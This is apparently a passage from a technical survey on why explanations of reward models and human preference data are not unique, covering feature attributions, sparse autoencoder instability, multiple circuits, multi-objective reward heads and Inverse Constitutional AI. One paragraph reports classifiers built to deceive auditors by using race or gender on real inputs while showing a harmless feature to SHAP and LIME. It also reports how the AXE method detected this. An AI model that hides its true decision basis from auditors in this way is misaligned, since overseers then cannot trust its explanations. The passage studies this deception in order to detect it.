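The ranges cover the three datasets and two choices of baseline. The first measure is strict, since replacing one feature out of three counts as a disagreement. A change of sign is more serious because it reverses the explanation. The models' decisions differed much less, on about 4–13% of applicants when each model accepted half of them. In two of the datasets, uncertainty about an applicant's prediction barely helped to identify whose explanation would vary.

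In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models only when both predicted the same class. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values fell below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. SHAP values differed far more between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, than between models of the same type. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high-risk, but the largest share went to prior convictions in one (38%) and to age in the other (42%).

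This happens because trees can represent interactions and linear models can't. If plain, long, listed, and long-and-listed responses are equally common, the closest linear approximation to the long-and-listed reward scores them −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With a pass mark of 0.5, the original reward and the approximation both pass only the long response with a list. But when a long response without a list is compared with a plain one, length gets an attribution of 0 under the original reward and 0.5 under the approximation.

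The two models agree on every class but compute different functions. This difference is easier to detect when auditing a reward model, because the auditor can see the scores. The approximation scores a long response above a plain one, while the original scores them equally.

Thackshanaramana identifies the type of model as the main source of disagreement, and reports perfect agreement within a type once differences in training were removed. This gives little reassurance about reward models, which are usually neural networks. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the paper's theory doesn't cover some of the variation among networks, and Brunet and colleagues found that changing the seed alone could alter the top features.

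It is also hard to tell how much a disagreement matters. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the most relevant features of models that make the same decision, but warns that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence that the models have different causal mechanisms. Two features with nearly equal shares of the attribution can swap ranks after a very small change in the model.

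Correlated features make reversals hard to avoid. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete (ranking every pair). Suppose length and lists carry nearly the same information, so that one good model relies on length and another on lists. A faithful ranking must change between the two models, so it is unstable. A ranking that stays the same either is wrong about one of the models or leaves length and lists unranked, which makes it incomplete. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions.

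One proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which produces a tie between interchangeable features. This tie describes the models as a group and may not hold for any individual model.

The proof doesn't prevent an auditor from explaining one frozen reward model, since stability under retraining isn't needed for that.

### Importance over all the good models

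An analyst can also report a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set, most simply as a range from lowest to highest. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) found in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* that such ranges are unstable. They resampled one dataset of 124 observations 500 times, with replacement, and the number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a model can be good without relying on the variable, and the second that every good model relies on it.

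Their alternative, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), combines the resamples. For each one, the analyst finds every model within the tolerance, measures the feature's importance in each model, and records the share of models in which it is at most k. The RID averages these shares:

RID(k) = average over resamples of (good models with importance ≤ k) / (all good models)

For example, suppose one resample has 4 good models, 3 of which rely on length, and another has 10, 5 of which rely on length. The shares are 75% and 50%, so the average share is 62.5%. Pooling all 14 models would give 57%, because the resample with more good models would count for more.

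In simulations where the true importance was known, intervals based on the RID contained it about 95% of the time. Donnelly and colleagues then applied the method to data on HIV in human cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, had an importance above zero in an average of 78.4% of good decision trees, the highest share of any gene. This share is not the probability that the gene affects HIV. The simple range included zero in 96.2% of resamples, so it would rarely have singled out the gene.

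The method needs every member of the Rashomon set, which nobody can list for neural reward models. An auditor could instead label each response by its length, use of lists and other properties, then fit small decision trees to the reward model's choices. The RID would show how many good trees rely on length and how many on lists. The auditor could then see that one property can stand in for the other, but the result would describe the trees and the chosen labels rather than the reward model.

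### Scoring rival attributions

An auditor with several attributions can judge them by comparing each with an ideal answer, or ground truth. For linear models, researchers often use the model's own weights as the ground truth. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that this approach can hide real differences between models.

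In one example, two linear models make similar predictions, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature's weight is therefore 2.3 times the second's in one model and 1.7 times in the other. Six standard measures for scoring attributions miss this difference because they compare only which features rank highest, their order or their signs. Both models have positive weights and rank the first feature higher, so any given attribution gets the same scores for both.

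The example is correct, but the problem arises because scoring by rank and sign ignores the sizes of the weights. A distance measure would give the attribution (0.7, 0.3) an error of zero for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The argument therefore counts against scoring by rank and sign, but not against other comparisons with a ground truth. A more serious obstacle for reward models is that nobody knows the true attribution for a large network.

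AXE, the method that Rawal, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no ground truth. It tests whether the features that an attribution calls important are enough to recover the model's prediction:

1. For each input, select the n features with the largest attributions.
2. Find the k most similar inputs in the dataset, using only those features.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those neighbours.
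4. Report how often the prediction is correct.

For the diabetes patient, with four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models built to deceive auditors. On realistic inputs, these models decided by race or gender. On the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generate, they used a harmless feature instead, so that those methods would report it. AXE scored the correct explanation highest in all ten cases. Of two older measures, which change a feature and record how the output changes, one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

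This is a good result against that form of deception, but AXE can't solve the auditor's main problem because it uses only the dataset, the model's predictions on it and the attributions. If two models make identical predictions on the data, any attribution gets the same AXE score for both, however much the models differ elsewhere. And if every long response in the data had a list and no short one did, matching neighbours on length or on lists would recover the predictions equally well, so attributions to length and to lists would both score 1.0.

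The 2026 paper defends part of this on principle, arguing that a model's behaviour outside the data shouldn't affect explanations of its behaviour on the data. This principle is sensible when the outside inputs are nonsense, such as a response with half its words deleted. But a policy in training may start to write long responses without lists, and the auditor needs to know how the reward model will score them. Readable test responses, such as edited pairs that differ in one property, are better for finding this out.

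### How much of this applies to reward models

Nearly all of these numbers come from ordinary classifiers that predicted outcomes such as loan defaults, insurance claims and diabetes, mostly from tables with at most a few dozen named columns. The news dataset in the study by Müller and colleagues, with texts averaging 43 words, was the closest to a reward model's input. None of these studies measured how often attributions for reward models disagree, so a figure such as 35.4% should not be read as an estimate for them. The reasons for disagreement still apply, and length, lists and headings are probably correlated in text much as income and debt are in credit records.

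Work on reward models uses attribution mainly for training. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among parts of a response, and gives the policy each share as reward when it completes that part. The paper proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other divisions with the same total would also leave it unchanged, for the same reason that potential-based shaping does. Successful training with these shares is therefore not evidence that they describe how the reward model computed its score.

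### From numbers to a sentence

An attribution is a list of numbers, and someone still has to put it into words. "Length 0.5, list 0.5" could become "the reward model values length and lists equally". That sentence drops the baseline and turns a result about one response into a claim about all of them. It also suggests that each property earns something by itself, which is false for the long-and-listed reward. Two other rewards give a long response with a list exactly the same Shapley values:

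| Reward | Plain | Long only | List only | Both | Shapley values for "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either property is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Half a point for each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The sentence describes only the bottom row well. Adding length to a plain response earns 0, 1 and 0.5 points under the three rewards, respectively, which distinguishes them. An auditor who has checked this could write a more accurate sentence about the top row: "This response earns one point more than a short response without a list, and would lose that point if either property were removed."

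Attributions to single words leave even more of the interpretation to the auditor. Suppose "apples" had the largest share of the reward for "I like apples". The auditor could write that the reward model favours fruit, or concrete nouns, or whatever word comes last. All three explanations fit the attribution, but they predict different scores for "I like chairs" and "Apples are what I like", so scoring those two texts would help the auditor choose between the explanations.

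## Explaining by concepts found in activations and text

Concept discovery can reveal preferences that an auditor wouldn't have guessed, whereas feature attribution can only divide a score among features the auditor has already chosen. A program searches for recurring patterns in a network's internal activations, or in numerical representations of the responses, and a language model then describes each pattern in words. But another run may find different patterns, and one pattern can often be described in several ways.

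### How a sparse autoencoder finds and names concepts

As a language model or reward model reads a text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, known as hidden vectors. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because each one may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few learned features, in the hope that these are easier to describe. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the usual form:

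z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

Here h is the hidden vector, z contains one activation per feature, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. The W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and the function σ sets most activations to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's activation.

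Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, without labels specifying which concepts to find. Older designs penalize the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. TopK designs don't need this penalty because they keep only the k largest activations and set the others to zero.

Researchers describe a feature by collecting texts that activate it and asking a language model what those texts have in common. They can check the description by asking a model to predict, from the description alone, which new texts will activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored descriptions this way on 100 texts that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical description captured much of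 a feature's behaviour but not all.

### One reward with one concept or two

A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying each number in its last hidden vector by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, x₁ for length and x₂ for lists, and the reward is

r = x₁ + x₂

An auditor could report two concepts, each with a weight of 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

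u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

In these coordinates the same reward is

r = √2 × u + 0 × v

In the rotated description, the reward depends only on u, with a weight of √2. The auditor might call u "elaborateness" and report that the model rewards elaborate responses. For a response with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the original description gives a reward of 3 + 1 = 4. The rotated one gives the same reward, since u = 4/√2 and √2 × 4/√2 = 4.

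The descriptions match on the score of every response, so no test of the scores can distinguish them, but they lead to different repairs. A developer who wants the model to stop rewarding lists can set the weight on x₂ to zero, but setting the weight on u to zero would also remove the reward for length.

### When sparsity settles the choice

An SAE tends to learn the axes that need fewer active features, and those axes depend on the texts. For simplicity, the table below allows negative activations.

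| Typical responses | Active features, original axes | Active features, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Long or listed, never both | 1 | 2 |
| Length and lists in equal amounts | 2 | 1 |
| Every mixture equally common | 2 | 2 |

Sparsity favours "length" and "lists" when the two properties usually occur separately, and "elaborateness" when they always occur together in equal amounts. If every mixture is equally common, neither set of axes is sparser, and the random starting weights may determine which set the SAE learns. The reward is x₁ + x₂ in all three rows, so an auditor who trains the SAE on different texts can get a different explanation of the same reward model.

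SAEs can also have more features than the vector has dimensions. Suppose half the responses have just one of two properties, being long or containing a list, and the other half have both. An SAE could learn one feature for length, one for lists and a third for the combination. Each response would then need only one active feature, compared with an average of 1.5 on the original axes, and the auditor would report three concepts instead of two.

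Gerasimov and colleagues tested this kind of ambiguity with artificial vectors whose true features they knew. Each vector was the sum of eight features from a set of 100 in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing under another seed. This is because any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so many other directions can substitute for the 20 true ones.

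### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose measured how often the choice remains open in real language models. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another to maximize the average cosine of the angle between paired directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

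Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. The proportion of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature's closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and their cosine similarity was only 0.10. An auditor who trained only the second SAE would have no reason to suspect that the first feature existed.

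Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change improves. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and overlap fell as the number of features grew. The result also depends on how overlap is measured. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average of each feature's best cosine similarity, the share of features whose best cosine similarity exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share like the one above. An auditor who reports that "most features are stable" should therefore state which measure was used.

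The missing features may not matter much. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature in one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the other 95. Roughly half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The researchers then deleted features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Deleting stable features did far more harm, even though they deleted four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

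Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but as a group they occupied a lower-dimensional region (a subspace) that was nearly the same from one SAE to another. Training with different seeds had apparently produced different axes for the same subspace, as in the rotated example. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

These results are compatible with the 30% figure, which comes from a far larger SAE and a stricter definition of a match. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) also reports that often fewer than half of SAE features persist across seeds, although broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. It recommends publishing feature stability alongside reconstruction error.

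An auditor could choose a more stable design, usually at some cost in accuracy. These are results for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity, where explained variance is the share of the variation in the hidden vectors that the SAE reproduces:

| SAE design | Unstable features | Stable features | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
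| TopK | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |

Stability across seeds is useful evidence because good descriptions can be misleading. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, some features still received high-scoring descriptions, but few of them reappeared under other seeds. But a feature may also reappear only because one SAE design always divides activation space in the same way.

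The study's results also may not apply to an audit of rewards, because it measured usefulness by reconstruction and next-token prediction, and a feature could matter little for both but still matter for the reward. A slur, for instance, is rare in ordinary text but might remove most of a response's score. The auditor would need to delete the reward model's unstable features and see how the scores change. If they change, it may be safer to report the contribution of the whole subspace, which is the same whichever axes are chosen within it (for example, x₁ + x₂ = √2 × u).

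### Several circuits for one behaviour

A list of features doesn't explain how a network combines them. For that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Circuits have the same problem of non-uniqueness. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated it with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including

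(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 such explanations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

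As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation. These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since two circuits count as different even if they differ in a single connection. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

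Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. For each model and word group, they extracted three circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output, which gave 75 circuits.

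The models seem to copy rare and common words by much the same mechanism, although the circuits for them contained different connections and those for rarer words were larger. Connections found with words in one frequency band also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact. An auditor who only compared the circuits' connections might have concluded that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

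Tests like these might be too weak to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in six networks that used different components for the two rules.

This is reassuring about only part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. It suggests that an auditor who finds two circuits should try each one on the other's inputs before reporting two mechanisms. But the study didn't cover features inside the components, or test whether more than one algorithm could describe the shared computation. An auditor eventually has to write down an algorithm, and many of the XOR explanations conflict over which algorithm is being computed.

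### Concepts inside a reward model

None of these experiments involved a reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an SAE into a reward model so that its score would be easy to take apart. They kept the first half of Llama 3's layers, passed the hidden vector for the last token through a TopK SAE, and computed the reward as

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

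where z₁ to z_M are the feature activations and training on preference pairs sets the weights w. For the 8B model there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o then described the features from texts that activated them.

The contributions listed in such an explanation add up exactly to the reward. The weights can also be tested, because changing w₁ should affect the rewards of only those responses that activate feature 1. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features, scores shifted as expected on the dataset they were targeting and barely changed on the original one.

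The features are probably not unique. This is a large TopK SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between the features such SAEs learn from different seeds. Another seed might well produce a different list of concepts with different weights.

The features' names are also open to question. One feature with a small positive weight is titled "Calculations and programming". Of its three example texts, one is about reusable code, and the other two put the final answer to a calculation in a box. "Technical content" fits all three texts, while "boxed final answers" fits two. Scoring a technical response with and without the box would show how much of the feature's contribution depends on the box.

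### Concepts in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied SAEs to preference data directly, without a reward model. The method has four steps:

1. Convert the two responses in each pair into vectors with a text-embedding model, and subtract one vector from the other.
2. Train an SAE on these differences, with 32 features of which about four are active for each pair. An activation's sign indicates which response has more of the property.
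3. Show GPT-5 five pairs that strongly activate a feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Repeat this five times and keep the description that best predicts the activations on 300 other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays constant.

Descriptions that don't predict the activations significantly better than chance are dropped, which leaves about 20 of the 32 features on average.

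Movva and colleagues measured fit with AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the SAE features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. The gap varied widely between datasets. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the features scored only 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the explanation lacked most of what the reward model had learned from that dataset.

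Fit also didn't determine how many concepts to report. Increasing the SAE from 32 features to 128 didn't improve the AUC on average, but it raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72 on the Community Alignment dataset. Some of the principles found by Inverse Constitutional AI, a baseline method, also remained significant predictors when combined with the SAE features. An auditor could use fit to defend any of these lists.

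Movva and colleagues also checked the features against explanations that annotators in Community Alignment had written for their choices. A language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore capture differences that annotators notice. But a third of the explanations matched inactive features, so the judge was fairly generous or the features fairly broad. Movva and colleagues also point out that people describe their own reasons imperfectly.

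Movva and colleagues briefly tested whether the features persist across seeds by training two SAEs on HH-RLHF and pairing their features by the similarity of the descriptions. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a very similar counterpart, and they print five examples but don't give the share that matched. One example pairs "does not provide concrete, actionable guidance for committing wrongdoing" with "refuses to provide advice for committing violence or murder". Only the first description fits a response that declines to help with tax fraud.

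With only 32 features, these SAEs may well be more stable than the much larger ones that Paulo and Belrose studied, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish this. A better test would be to train about ten SAEs and count how many features keep the same direction and the same effect on the chance of winning.

Even a perfectly stable feature can support rival explanations. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. The result could also mean that the annotators didn't care about the environment, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. "Dislikes sustainability" and "dislikes irrelevant material" fit these pairs about equally well, but would predict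 different winners for a prompt about reducing household waste.

Changing the data can show whether a feature matters for training, though it may not settle what the feature means. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. These pairs evidently had a large effect, but in many of them one response refused and the other contained unsafe material, so voters might have disliked refusals, liked the unsafe material, or both. A related preference for sexual content persisted after the researchers removed pairs with explicit refusals, which suggests that dislike of refusals wasn't the only cause.

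### Heads with names chosen in advance

Some developers name the concepts first and train a reward model to measure them. The 2024 paper *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separate outputs for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. Another network sets the weight of each output in the final score based on the prompt.

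Even here, the explanation depends on the choice of axes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues explain in ArmoRM's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, that the model adjusts its heads before weighting them, mainly to reduce a bias towards verbosity. Suppose the adjusted helpfulness score is helpfulness minus half of verbosity. Then "a weight of 1 on adjusted helpfulness" and "a weight of 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on verbosity" describe the same reward, but only the second makes it obvious that verbosity counts against a response.

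An informal audit of ArmoRM tested whether each head alone could predict which response people preferred. A head passed if it scored the preferred response higher in at least 65% of pairs, with a statistically significant difference.

| Dataset | Pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench, with pairs designed to test particular abilities | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
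| HelpSteer2, with pairs that differ in overall quality | 799 | 18 of 19 |

The audit's explanation is that too many qualities vary at once in HH-RLHF for any single head to predict the winner. That is plausible, but the test has a flaw that affects all three rows. It checks whether a head predicts preferences rather than whether the head measures the quality it is named after. The verbosity head failed because it scored the preferred response higher in only 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but a perfect measure of verbosity would also fail if annotators usually preferred the less verbose response. A head that measured general quality could pass even if it were named after some other quality.

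Pairs that differ mainly in one quality are a better test, and the audit included some built from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on five scales. On pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head scored the more verbose response higher 95% of the time. The complexity head was right on 86% of the pairs that differed mainly in complexity, though there were only 35 of them. These results are less surprising because the heads were trained on ratings from an earlier dataset that used the same five scales.

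The helpfulness head did less well. It was right on 67% of the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, while four other heads were right on 71–72%. The audit calls two of those four "engagement" and "harmlessness", but neither name is in the official list of heads, so it is unclear which qualities those two heads were trained to measure. Even so, "general quality" describes the helpfulness head about as well as "helpfulness" does.

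## Explaining by written principles

An auditor can also ask a language model for explanations directly. The model reads preference pairs and proposes principles such as "select the response that is more concise", and the auditor keeps the principles that best predict the labels. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret features inside a network, but something still has to apply the principles to new pairs, usually another language model with its own preferences.

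### Inverse Constitutional AI

In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write a constitution, and a language model uses it to label preference pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which Findeis and colleagues introduced, starts from the labels and works back to a list of principles. It looks for the constitution c that maximizes

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

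Here p_o are the original labels, and p_M(c) are the labels a language model M chooses with constitution c in its prompt. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. Because agreement depends on M, the best constitution for one model may not be best for another.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model one labelled pair and ask for rules that might explain the choice. Repeat this for the other pairs, using one prompt that asks for bad traits and another that doesn't.
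2. Convert the proposed principles into vectors and group similar ones.
3. Keep one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Ask a language model which response each principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant, and compare these votes with the labels.
5. Discard principles that don't help to predict the labels and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keep the top n.

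A language model then labels pairs with the finished constitution in its prompt, ideally pairs that played no part in building it.

Each principle proposed in step 1 is a guess based on a single pair. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many principles were too specific to the pair they came from, and that the random choice in step 3 could let one of these represent a whole group. It instead keeps the principle nearest the centre of the group, which makes step 3 less arbitrary, but step 1 can still produce different principles in different runs.

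### Tests on data with known rules

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on artificial data. Each dataset had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The "arbitrary" rules preferred cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The "conventional" rules preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third dataset reversed the conventional labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, proposed the principles and applied them. For comparison, it also labelled the pairs without a constitution. These are average agreement rates over six runs:

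| Rules behind the labels | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Conventional | 100% | 92.2% |
| Conventional, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The constitutions clearly changed the model's choices when its own preferences didn't match the labels. But the scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same pairs used to write the constitutions.

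The labels didn't determine the wording of the principles. For the ice cream rule, the best-scoring constitution named lemon, the median one "a citrus flavor option" and the worst "a tangy treat for refreshment". The citrus wording implies that orange would beat vanilla, a pair the lemon wording doesn't cover. The length of the list was also a poor guide to the number of rules. Three rules had produced the data, but lists of three principles reproduced 75.0% of the labels, compared with 86.7% for lists of five and 90.0% for lists of ten.

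The paper states the colour rule as preferring green over blue, but the best constitution, which matched up to 96.7% of the labels, has two principles favouring blue. A constitution that got all ten colour pairs wrong could match at most 20 of the 30 labels, or 67%. The labels therefore probably favoured blue, which would make the constitution a more accurate description of them than the paper's stated rule.

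### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues argue that a constitution is not a decision rule by itself, because it doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. They divide the work among three components. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator, here a language model, applies each principle to each pair of responses and votes for response A, response B or "not applicable". An executor uses the constitution to make the final choice. In ICAI, the executor is usually a language-model judge, which reads the principles and both responses and picks a winner without showing how it weighed the principles.

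The study used three datasets: AlpacaEval (responses to instructions), Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It used six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. That made 18 combinations of dataset and model, each with 520 or 800 training pairs and 128 or 400 test pairs.

For each combination, the researchers generated 400 candidate principles and reduced them to 100 by clustering. They then built a constitution of 30, starting from an empty list and repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. This search returns one of about 3 × 10²⁵ possible sets of 30 principles from the 100.

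Each principle was measured by its coverage, the share of pairs it applies to, and its accuracy on those pairs. A principle can have high accuracy while applying to very few pairs. On AlpacaEval, half of the 30 principles selected with DeepSeek applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs, and the median accuracy was 100%. At least half of the 30 applied to none of the 128 test pairs.

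### Two constitutions for PRISM

The two closely matched PRISM constitutions mentioned earlier came from DeepSeek (65.7% of test labels) and GPT-4o-mini (66.0%), a difference of about one pair in 400. These principles come from the first ten in each:

| DeepSeek v3.1: "Select the response that..." | GPT-4o-mini: "Select the response that..." |
|---|---|
| "focuses on interpersonal relationships context" | "includes practical cashflow management advice" |
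| "fully embodies the character's traits" | "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" |
| "provides more detailed meal descriptions" | "acknowledges complexity in celebrity influence" |

An auditor who read only the first list might conclude that PRISM's participants valued attention to relationships, and one who read only the second might conclude that they wanted practical advice.

Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs because their test accuracies were close, so the example shows that such pairs of constitutions exist, but not that they are common. They also don't report how often the two constitutions led to different choices, so it is unclear whether the constitutions conflict in practice. A different model acted as judge for each constitution, so some of the accuracy may come from the judges rather than the principles.

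### One constitution, different decisions

Suppose three principles in a constitution apply to a pair of responses. Two favour response A, and the third, which is the most accurate on the training data, favours response B. A majority vote picks A, while a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks B. Both are reasonable ways to use the same constitution.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use "discretion" for the freedom to decide cases where principles conflict or none of them clearly applies. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarizes their finding that such cases make up a large part of the preference data used in alignment. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when the relevant principles all favored the same response.

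Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters by keeping each constitution fixed. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the language-model judge was right on 64.5% of test pairs and the majority vote on 60.7%. They made the same choice on 73.4% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is

0.645 × 0.607 + 0.355 × 0.393 ≈ 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53

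or about 53% of pairs. The observed figure is well above that, so the two executors have something in common, though still far from enough to make them interchangeable. The same three numbers imply that both were wrong on about 24% of pairs, compared with the 14% expected from independent errors. One reason could be noisy labels that no sensible principle would predict. Another is that the same language model supplied both the judge's choices and the votes, and could carry the same preferences into both.

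The two executors chose different winners on the remaining 26.6% of pairs. This comprises 15.2% where the judge was right and 11.4% where the majority vote was right, so the judge was right in about 57% of these cases. Whatever the judge added to the principles helped, but only modestly.

Some of the disputes probably arose because there were too few votes. Each selected principle applied to about 17% of test pairs on average, so a constitution of 30 principles produced only about five votes per pair. Ties are common with so few votes, and the majority rule settled them by choosing response A.

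The executor also affects which constitutions seem to fit equally well. These are the test accuracies of the two PRISM constitutions under different executors:

| Executor | DeepSeek's constitution | GPT-4o-mini's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| Priority vote | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| Decision tree trained on the votes | 64.0% | 52.2% |

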